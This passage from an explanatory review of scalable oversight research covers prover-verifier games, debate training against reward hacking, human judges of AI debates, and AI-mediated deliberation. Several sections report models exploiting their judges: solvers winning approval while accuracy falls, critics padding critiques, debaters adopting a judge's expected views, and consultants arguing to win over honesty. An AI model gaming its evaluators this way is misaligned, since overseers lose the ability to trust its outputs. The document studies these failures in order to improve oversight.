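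To counter this, the team set up a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which estimates whether they are correct. The prover has two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, wrong solutions that convince it. The ideal outcome has two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover always gives a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it.
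- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, labeled using known answers, and then train the prover against it. The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem and role. If V′ is positive, the prover earns +V′ when the solution's correctness fits the role and −V′ when it doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the prover earns −1.

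A version of the reward that put correctness before persuasiveness worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of finding errors. They needed wrong solutions that looked like right ones, so that the verifier had to check the mathematics.

For the main human test, 75 people judged an even mix of correct and wrong solutions within the 45-second limit. The team excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. Over successive rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. The prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers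 call a "legibility tax".

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid this loss of accuracy. One model solves the problem, and a second learns to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. Accuracy did not fall, but the researchers left systematic tests with people for later work.

The wrong solutions in Kirchner's main test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the test did not measure how well people detect deception. The evidence on the sneaky prover comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute per solution. Their accuracy fell over the rounds, but they judged the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could therefore have contributed to the decline, although practice should have improved their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

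The pilot also included a prover that earned reward only for convincing the verifier, whether its solution was right or wrong. This is the closest of their setups to RLHF. People's accuracy on its solutions did not change significantly over the rounds, so Kirchner's results don't support Wen's finding on this point, though the pilot was too weak to rule out an effect.

A small verifier can therefore substitute for hurried people when the goal is clearer solutions. The method requires known answers during training. Adults are largely familiar with school mathematics, so most of the improvement probably came from solutions being easier to follow.

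### Training with an opponent

Another approach is to give the judge an opponent's critique during training. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that training debaters helped a judge reach more correct verdicts, which earlier attempts at such training had failed to do. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether debate could also stop a model from learning to exploit its judge. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces the human rater.

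The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The problems resembled those in a difficult American school mathematics competition. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, a second copy of the model critiqued the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

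In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's evaluations also became less careful and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the reliability of the judge's verdicts stayed about the same for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. A model trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

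(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The researchers consider the stability more important than the two extra points. On a task with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

The comparison rests on only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the right answers. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and trained the solver on only about half of each batch. Slower training may therefore explain part of the delay before the solver began exploiting the judge.

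In a further test, the team told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but during training it went back to solving the problems correctly and reached about its usual peak accuracy. Similarly, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one, and by late in training it rarely confirmed any. The researchers call instructions to mislead "a relatively mild stress test" and leave tests of deception learned in training to later work.

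The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. In a separate experiment, the model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for it, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the right verdict. OpenAI's summary model had a similar gap between what it could detect and what it could communicate.

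Extra rounds of debate made little difference to the normal judge. But when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to short replies, letting the solver answer the critique helped further. A hurried person may be more like the weakened judge, though no people judged these debates.

The judge and debaters were similar models with similar training, and the researchers caution that a gap between people and a much more capable AI could cause different kinds of failure. They also expect value judgements to be harder than mathematics, because the debate has no objective answer to rely on and a judge may find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones. In a shorter article, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team plans for people to design the rules of debate and audit the results rather than judge individual outputs,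 since a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens.

### The missing experiment

Researchers would have to vary training, assistance and time separately to find out whether assistance protects human judges from a model trained to win approval. In the eight resulting conditions, judges would see wrong outputs from the model before or after that training, with or without an AI assistant, and with a short or ample time limit. For the reading questions, the short limit could be Wen's three minutes, and the ample one would have to allow time to read the whole story.

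The main measure would be how much more often judges accept wrong outputs from the trained model than from the untrained one. In Wen's first reading experiment, the difference was 24 percentage points.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The excess disappears with ample time, even without assistance | The trained model benefited from judges' lack of time |
| Assistance helps when time is short but adds nothing when it is ample | The assistant mainly saves effort |
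| The excess survives ample time but disappears with assistance | The assistant supplies something that more time does not |
| Assistance reduces errors on the untrained model's outputs but not on the trained model's | Gains measured on ordinary mistakes do not carry over to models trained on approval |
| The excess survives both ample time and assistance | The judges and the assistant miss the same errors, or the assistant can't explain them convincingly |

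If the excess disappears only when judges have assistance, the judges may have lacked specialist knowledge, or the trained model's outputs may have drawn their attention away from its mistakes. Repeating the experiment with specialists as judges would help distinguish between these explanations.

To show that assistance counters the effect of training, an experiment would have to find that it lowers the false positive rate more on the trained model's outputs than on the untrained model's. Suppose assistance lowers the rate from 41% to 25% on the untrained model's outputs and from 65% to 49% on the trained model's. The trained model's rate is still 24 points higher, the same gap as without assistance. If assistance instead lowers the trained model's rate to 30%, the gap shrinks to 5 points, so assistance has removed most of what training added.

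The judges would also have to see correct outputs, because a judge who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero. The researchers would need to record the assistant's own verdicts to check whether judges were just deferring to it. They should give the model everything it needs to answer correctly, to avoid the flaw that Chandna and colleagues found. Testing a third model, trained only on correctness, would show how much of the excess comes from outputs that are harder to read, as in Kirchner's first experiment.

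This would take a lot of people's time. A good chance of detecting a 10-point change in the excess would require roughly 800 judgements of wrong outputs per condition, assuming false positive rates near 50% and independent judgements. If judges spent half an hour on each item in the four conditions with ample time, those conditions alone would take about 1,600 hours, compared with 150 for Wen's whole human study. Detecting a 20-point change would take about a quarter as many judgements.

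Even this experiment would give the assistant an advantage, because the model would have learned only what unassisted judges accept. If developers trained the model on assisted ratings, it would learn what judges accept even with the assistant's help. A harder test would therefore be to train the model on the approval of assisted people, then have experts with no time limit check the outputs those people accepted. The Google DeepMind team's debate experiment did something similar, with a model as the judge and an answer key in place of the experts.

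## Debates before judges with strong prior beliefs

People who evaluate claims about health or technology often already have an opinion, which may be wrong, unlike the judges in the reading experiments, who had never seen the story. Two experiments tested whether debates between AI models help judges with prior opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues used claims about little-known technologies. In both, judges were more accurate after a debate than before it, whereas consultancy did not improve accuracy overall.

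### Mistaken beliefs and different values

Suppose the daughter of the woman with the irregular heartbeat opposes the blood thinner because she thinks it does nothing to prevent strokes. Her belief is mistaken, and trial results could correct it. If she accepts that the drug prevents strokes but still considers a serious bleed worse, her values differ from her mother's, and only this disagreement is a value gap.

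People often argue about facts and values at once. Whether surgical masks block more particles than cloth ones is a question of fact, but whether schools should require masks also depends on how much discomfort is worth accepting to prevent an infection. Someone who opposes the requirement may be reluctant to accept the fact because it helps the other side. In an interview with Nautilus, the researcher Oktar calls beliefs that tie people to their families, religions or political groups "functional beliefs". Giving one up involves a personal loss, so he doesn't expect information alone to change such beliefs much.

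Judges may therefore resist a correct answer because of who they are or whom they trust. Experiments on such questions resemble a value gap more closely than reading tests do, but they still differ from one because the questions have an answer key. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised subjects because, they note, an experiment on a question without a right answer could show that a debate changed judges' minds but not that it improved their judgement.

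### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics as judges. The skeptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges had to decide whether claims were true, such as the claim that pregnant women with the virus have a higher risk of severe illness. They gave an initial answer and their confidence in it, went through three rounds with two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, which they could question, and then answered again.

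The models could cite both reliable and misleading web pages, which the judges could not open. The team told the consultant that winning mattered more than complete honesty. They collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, each lasting about 11 minutes.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's advantage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% | 10.1 points |
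| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate's 4.7-point advantage over consultancy among skeptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The published counts are compatible with anything from about a 4-point advantage for consultancy to a 14-point advantage for debate. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for skeptics and for people with mainstream views, so the results don't show that it works better for the mainstream group. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, but that difference was not significant once the researchers allowed for repeated judgements by the same people (p = 0.13).

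The results suggest that the skeptics trusted the consultant less, and that this helped their accuracy more than it hurt it. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, skeptics were right in 47% of sessions afterwards, compared with 29% for mainstream judges. When it argued for the right answer, skeptics were right in 82% of sessions and mainstream judges in 86%.

The published results also make it possible to work out how often judges switched in each direction.

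| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers that judges corrected | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Right first answers that judges abandoned | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Debate was therefore no better than consultancy at correcting mistaken judges. Its whole advantage came from judges who had started with the right answer, because they were harder to mislead when an opponent argued back than when they heard only a consultant. But an opponent also makes it harder to correct a judge. When a consultant argued for the right answer to a judge who had started with the wrong one, the judge switched 75% of the time, far more often than in debate.

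Judges were less likely to correct a wrong answer if they had been confident in it. After a debate, they corrected 62% of their low-confidence errors but 33% of their high-confidence errors. After consultancy, they corrected 42% of their high-confidence errors, but the difference from debate could be due to chance.

Debate did make judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman's team measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always gives 50% scores 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. After consultancy, they would have scored better by always giving 50%.

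### Were the judges comparable, and were their beliefs strong?

The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practiced. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate, so they did not know much more about COVID-19, but careful people may benefit more from an argument. It would be fairer to compare the debates with only these 51 judges' consultancy sessions.

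It is also unclear how much the judges' views about the pandemic affected their answers. If the effect had been large, mainstream judges should have started well ahead, but their initial lead was only 2 points in debate and 4 in consultancy. Some claims were about politically divisive topics, such as masks or hydroxychloroquine, while others had little to do with anyone's identity, such as the claim that flying has helped bats evolve protection against viruses. Results for only the claims on which the two groups disagreed would better test whether debate can overcome a strong belief.

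The answer key came from *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 1,504 claims based on news reports. Graduate students judged each claim against the abstract of one scientific article that the news report had cited, and produced false claims by rewriting true ones. A claim that one abstract supports may still be wrong, and a judge who knew of better evidence would then lose marks for rejecting it. Rahman's team tried to remove claims that were vague or likely to go out of date, which probably reduced the problem.

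### Starting below chance

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people would have weaker beliefs, including mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft. Judges first chose between two opposing general statements, such as whether or not people have built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, and gave their confidence. The false specific statement always fitted the false general one, so a judge with a mistaken general belief would tend to get both wrong.

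Each judge then read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the specific question again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and the judges were not allowed to look anything up. The experiment had 507 human judges across all conditions, but the best-known result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from only 92 of them.

These 92 judges gave 38 right answers before the debate and 53 after it. This 16-point rise in accuracy is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but more than half of it only brought the judges up to chance. The test also doesn't show whether they ended up better than guessing. The 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%, and someone tossing a coin 92 times would get 53 or more heads about 9% of the time.

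The judges' overall initial accuracy was low mainly because 45 of them held a mistaken general belief. Those judges were right 20% of the time before the debate and 44.4% after it, while the other 47 went from 61.7% to 70.2%. The researchers kept the two groups about equal in size, so the low initial accuracy partly reflects how they put the sample together.

After the debates, 19 of the 54 judges who had been wrong switched answers, but only 4 of the 38 who had been right did. Mere confusion could also cause a drift towards 50%, but both groups should then have switched at about the same rate, and accuracy would have reached only about 46%. The debates therefore moved people towards the truth. However, they may only have cancelled the appeal of a plausible falsehood and left judges to guess, which would also produce lopsided switching and a final accuracy of 50%.

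Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, so their answers can be added to those of the 92 to check this.

| Judges | Number | Before | After | 95% interval for "after" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 47% to 67% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 54% to 71% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 45% to 63% |
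| These three groups combined | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 53% to 64% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 38% to 60% |

The combined group started close to chance and finished clearly above it. The interval is slightly too narrow if people in the same discussion had read the same debate, but the final result is far enough above chance to allow for that. A gain of about 10 points from an ordinary starting point is better evidence for debate than a gain of 16 points from an unusually low one. But a judge who is right 59% of the time on a two-way choice is still a poor source of ratings for training a model.

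Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The combined debate group scored about 10 points higher than the consultancy group, but with only 80 people in consultancy, the true difference could be from about −2 to +22 points. Consultancy's clearest effect was to raise judges' confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

Among the 324 debate judges, those with a mistaken general belief went from 28% to 44% accuracy. They gained the most, but they had the most room to improve and still finished below chance. Many read a true account alongside a false one and stayed with the one that fitted their existing beliefs.

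Another 89 people read a debate about one specific statement, then answered a question about a different statement on the same technology. This tested whether a debate changes people's general belief or only supplies the answer to one question. The group scored 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, but the researchers' interval for the second score, 49% to 67%, again includes chance.

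The researchers wrote the statements from sources such as NASA's website, and no specialists checked them. One statement they count as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A well-informed judge could dispute this, depending on what counts as an organ.

Model judges gave mixed results, partly because they already answered most questions correctly before the debate. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not a significant change, and that of Gemma, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed models to hold the mistaken general belief. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% after it, whereas people with mistaken beliefs became more accurate. However, instructing a model to adopt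 a view is a poor substitute for actually believing it. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if given a strong enough reason, and it may have been unclear which instruction took priority.

Rahman's team also tested GPT-4o as a judge, giving it the backgrounds and COVID-19 views of the human participants. These model judges were more accurate than the people, at 78.5% after a debate. Only the debaters facing the model judges knew each judge's background and could adapt to it.

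### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges would do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but had never met, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest figure for human judges in the study. But after the debate, weighting led to the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority did, which is too few to show that it helps.

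Simple probability explains most of what voting added. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their errors independently, their majority is right with probability:

3p² − 2p³

For the combined group, whose members were right 58.6% of the time, the formula predicts 62.8%, almost exactly the observed accuracy. When judges are wrong more often than right, the formula predicts that groups will be less accurate than individuals. People with a mistaken general belief were right 44% of the time after a debate, so it predicts 41% for groups of them. Groups in which most members had started with such a belief were right 41.7% of the time.

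Voting helps to cancel out individual judges' mistakes but reinforces mistakes that most of them share. On controversial subjects, people with the same politics or news sources tend to make the same mistakes. Including people with different beliefs can improve a panel, but only if enough of them are right.

Group discussion did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked online for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, one person talked with two models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and confidence again rose by 5 points.

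Judges' confidence was still somewhat useful. Among judges who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A supervisor could act on confident verdicts and send the rest elsewhere, but about one in four of the confident verdicts would be wrong.

Agreement among AI judges can hide an error. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer whether or not their own was right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, with each judge given a different invented background. The researchers varied the models and backgrounds together, so it is unclear which helped.

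### Evidence or the clash of arguments?

Debate gives a judge facts from both sides and makes each side answer the other. The facts help a judge who is unfamiliar with the topic. Rebuttal could help further if it exposes a misleading argument that the judge would have believed even with all the facts.

In one published debate, the honest debater pointed out that the supersonic airliner Concorde had entered service in 1976 and that the United States had prohibited civil supersonic flights over its territory in 1973. The opponent replied, without evidence, that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. The judge could reject this reply only by trusting the honest debater's facts. A judge who thought that no such aircraft had ever flown learned a fact they could have quickly found in an encyclopedia. The debate in this example helped mostly by supplying knowledge.

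Research on conspiracy theories shows that evidence can change even strong beliefs without a debater arguing the other side. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, the effect remained after most of the changes the researchers made to the conversation. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters much more than the team had thought, provided it addresses what a person actually believes.

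The adviser in those conversations argued against false beliefs, as did the consultants in Rahman's experiment who argued for the correct answer and corrected three quarters of mistaken judges. Costello and his colleagues warn that the same method could persuade people to believe in conspiracies. An opponent is useful because a judge doesn't know whether their adviser is arguing for something true, but as in the reading experiments, the opponent protects the judge partly by supplying missing evidence.

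Neither experiment separates the effect of hearing a rebuttal from the effect of getting facts from both sides, because a judge in consultancy gets neither. In Carro's experiment, the judge in consultancy also had less to read, since the consultant could write only 300 words and the two debaters up to 600 between them. Rahman and colleagues found that debaters relied on conflicting evidence in about two thirds of debates, more often than consultants did, but this doesn't show what changed the judges' minds.

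Parrish's work with stories is still the closest thing to a direct test. Quotations from both sides helped judges, and the arguments added no further benefit. But those judges could look at the story, and people who can't check a source may need an opponent more. An opponent also doesn't guarantee that evidence will decide the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks shifted people's verdicts even when both debaters had the same facts.

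Researchers could separate the effect of supplied knowledge from that of rebuttal by giving some judges a plain list of the evidence from both sides, others two opposing cases written independently, and others a full debate. All three versions would need the same facts and about the same length. If judges did as well with the list as with the debate, the gain would come from supplied knowledge. If they did better with the debate than with the two separate cases, rebuttal would be contributing. The comparison would be most informative for judges who start out confident and wrong, because in Rahman's debates these judges were the most likely to keep their answers.

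## Questions with no agreed answer

An experiment can't score the daughter as right or wrong if she accepts every trial result on the blood thinner but still considers a serious bleed worse than a stroke. If researchers used the majority view of cardiologists as the answer key, her score would measure how closely her priorities match the cardiologists', and an assistant could raise it by persuading her to adopt theirs.

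### What to measure instead of accuracy

Researchers can measure several other things, but an assistant could improve any of them without improving anyone's judgement.

| Measure | What it records | How an assistant could raise it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement after reflection | Whether people approve of a judgement after hearing arguments and thinking it over | Leave out the objections that would have changed their minds |
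| Stability | Whether people give the same judgement on another day, or when the question has different wording | Make them more stubborn, or repeat the same one-sided case each time |
| Agreement across groups | Whether people who started on different sides accept the same answer | Wear down the minority, or write something too vague to reject |
| Fit with what the person wanted | How many of a person's wishes the result meets | Persuade the person to want what the model already offers |

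The daughter and her whole family might approve of the drug for years because a leaflet never mentioned bleeding. Their judgement would be endorsed, stable and unanimous, but they would have made it without knowing about that risk.

A change of opinion is just as hard to interpret. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of views about immigration after a short chat with an AI. The person may have reconsidered, been tired, or deferred to the AI because it sounded confident. Asking again a month later, after the person has heard the other side, would rule out tiredness and some of the deference.

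### Steering a model towards a hidden wish

People often can't say exactly what they want until someone asks the right question. Zhou, Xi and colleagues studied this problem in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), using a form of sandwiching in which a non-expert has to get a model to write a professional specification for a website. Their system starts from a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform, and divides the project into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system keeps a summary of the answers and uses it to revise the remaining questions.

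The main experiment used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, in place of a non-expert human user in all 37 test cases. To define what this user wanted, the researchers had language models write a specification of a real website. The simulated user could read this document, but the system asking the questions could not. Language models then turned the document into a checklist and judged what share of its items the new specification met.

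| Model writing the specification | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The published headline figure, a 54% improvement, is for Gemini and compares the tree with ordinary conversation. Gemini did worse with ordinary conversation than without it. Compared with asking no questions, the tree improved Gemini's results by 19% and Claude's by only about two percentage points.

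DeepSeek-R1, which simulated the user, was also an imperfect substitute for a person. Human annotators who answered a sample of the system's questions agreed with each other 72% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 matched their agreed answers 68% of the time.

One hired non-expert used the system on ten cases, working from requirements the researchers supplied. The specifications met more of the checklist as this person answered more questions, but Zhou and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary conversation. In one published exchange about a tool for monitoring website speed, the person answered two of three questions by accepting whatever the model recommended. The finished specification lost marks for omitting a command-line tool for technical staff, which the real website had, but it's not obvious that a non-expert would want one.

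The study therefore does have an answer key, contained in the document. It tests whether easy questions can draw out wishes that are already written down, which mainly saves the user effort. The checklist also doesn't penalise unwanted features, so a specification that included everything a website might need would score well.

With real users, researchers would have to decide when to record what each user wanted. If they record it before the conversation, a user who learns something and changes their mind will seem to have got a worse result. If they record it afterwards, a model can score well by changing the user's wishes to suit its plan.

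Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, using only the simulated user's reactions. The model lost reward whenever the user answered "don't care". After training, the share of checklist items met rose from 52.7% to 53.6%. A model could earn the same reward by asking only about things people already have opinions on and never raising a choice they had overlooked.

### Debates on moral dilemmas

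An earlier study by the team behind the debates on little-known technologies used questions with no answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners, with no human judges. The researchers could not calculate the judge's accuracy, so they recorded which side each debater chose to defend, how often it won, and how another model rated its arguments.

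The researchers first asked the four models each of 300 questions several times, in different words, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent. This is a reasonable way to identify beliefs, but it also removes the questions on which the models were undecided.

Before choosing a side, each model read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it. The models often switched to the side they expected this judge to favour, but rarely switched when they had no description. The description was false, since the researchers had told the real judge to be objective. But if people were judging, a model that adopts their opinions would probably win their approval without helping them think.

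The models won more often when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. On a typical question, it chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing, and the researchers themselves suspect its prior opinions mattered a lot.

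When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it preferred the ones that models had made against their own beliefs, rating them clearer and more relevant. These ratings conflict with the win rates, and without an answer key there is no way to tell which measure to trust.

Checking whether verdicts were stable revealed one fault in the judging. When debaters took turns, the one who spoke second won far more often than chance would predict in five of the six pairings of models. A verdict shouldn't depend on who speaks last, so researchers can recognise this as an error even if they don't know which side was right.

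### Statements that a group will endorse

The largest experiments on AI help with contested questions measured endorsement and agreement among real people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The questions included whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatise the National Health Service.

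1. About five people each write a short opinion in private.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the leading statements.
4. The group ranks the statements, and each person writes a critique of the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

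In one experiment with 439 people in 75 groups, one member of each group acted as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. These mediators were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

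Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their own positions before and after the process. They measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Among 1,692 people in 349 groups, agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change.

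The team then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. There was some evidence that opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

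These are good results if the goal is a statement that a group can accept, but they don't show that the group's opinion became better informed. The assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include, and the system did not check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. A group could therefore reach a unanimous view about prisons because one member made a false claim about reoffending that nobody questioned.

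The system also selects statements for predicted approval, and the experiment measures approval. In Wen's experiment, approval rose while correctness barely changed, but Wen had an answer key that revealed the problem. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the Habermas Machine, suggests that selecting for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements. It also points out that nobody can easily check whether a statement fairly represents a thousand opinions, which is itself a scalable oversight problem.

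According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), another critic, Volpe, argues that steering a discussion towards consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not advocate this. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science* (2025) summarises a letter to *Science* in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise a different concern, that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood how it worked and thought it more objective than it was.

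Tessler and colleagues anticipate some of this, suggesting that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, even if they don't share every view in it. There is some evidence that the system treated minorities fairly. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions carried about 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But if people endorse a statement because it is fair, their endorsement is even weaker evidence that its conclusion is right.

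### Agreement and shared reasons

Two people can agree on a decision for unrelated reasons, or disagree while understanding exactly why. The Deliberative Reason Index, a measure from political science, tries to separate agreement from shared reasoning. Participants rate statements about an issue and rank the possible decisions. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate (r) and how closely their rankings correlate (d). The index is:

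1 − 2 × (average of |r − d| over all pairs)

If the mother's and daughter's ratings of statements about strokes and bleeds correlate at 0.2, and so do their rankings of the treatments, the index is 1, its highest value, even though they mostly disagree. If an assistant then persuades the daughter to rank the treatments almost as her mother does, but her ratings stay the same, d rises to 0.9 and the index falls to −0.4. They agree more about what to do, but the daughter's choice no longer matches her reasons.

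An assistant could still raise the index by giving everyone the same neat account of which reasons lead to which decision. The index also doesn't measure whether the reasons are true.

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) used the index to study 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were as respectful as people and gave reasons just as well, but the index rose only slightly, and mostly on practical questions rather than ethical ones. The groups also began with about a third of the variety of views found in human assemblies. A panel of AI judges that agrees on an ethical question may therefore have agreed from the start.

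Another approach is to compare an assistant's influence with that of a process people already consider fair. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans for their views on policy proposals before and after a roughly ten-minute conversation with one of six AI models. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls.

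The average changes in opinion after these conversations correlated with the changes in the polls, but those among people who talked to the AI about travel did not. This suggests that the models gave people some of the same considerations they would have met in a poll. But a model could also move opinions in the same direction by manipulating people, and Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to use the comparison as a training target.

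### How much of a value gap is factual?

Some disputes that seem to be about values would disappear if people agreed on the facts. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients like the mother, the drug prevents 30 strokes a year and causes 10 serious bleeds. The mother considers a stroke and a bleed equally bad, so she wants the drug. The daughter considers a bleed twice as bad as a stroke and believes the drug prevents only 5 strokes. By her reckoning, the drug does as much harm as 20 strokes while preventing only 5.

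If an assistant shows her the real figure, she should accept the drug, because preventing 30 strokes outweighs harm equal to 20 strokes. She and her mother still weigh bleeds differently, but they now agree about what to do. But if she considers a bleed four times as bad as a stroke, the harm equals 40 strokes, and she should refuse the drug even when she knows all the facts.

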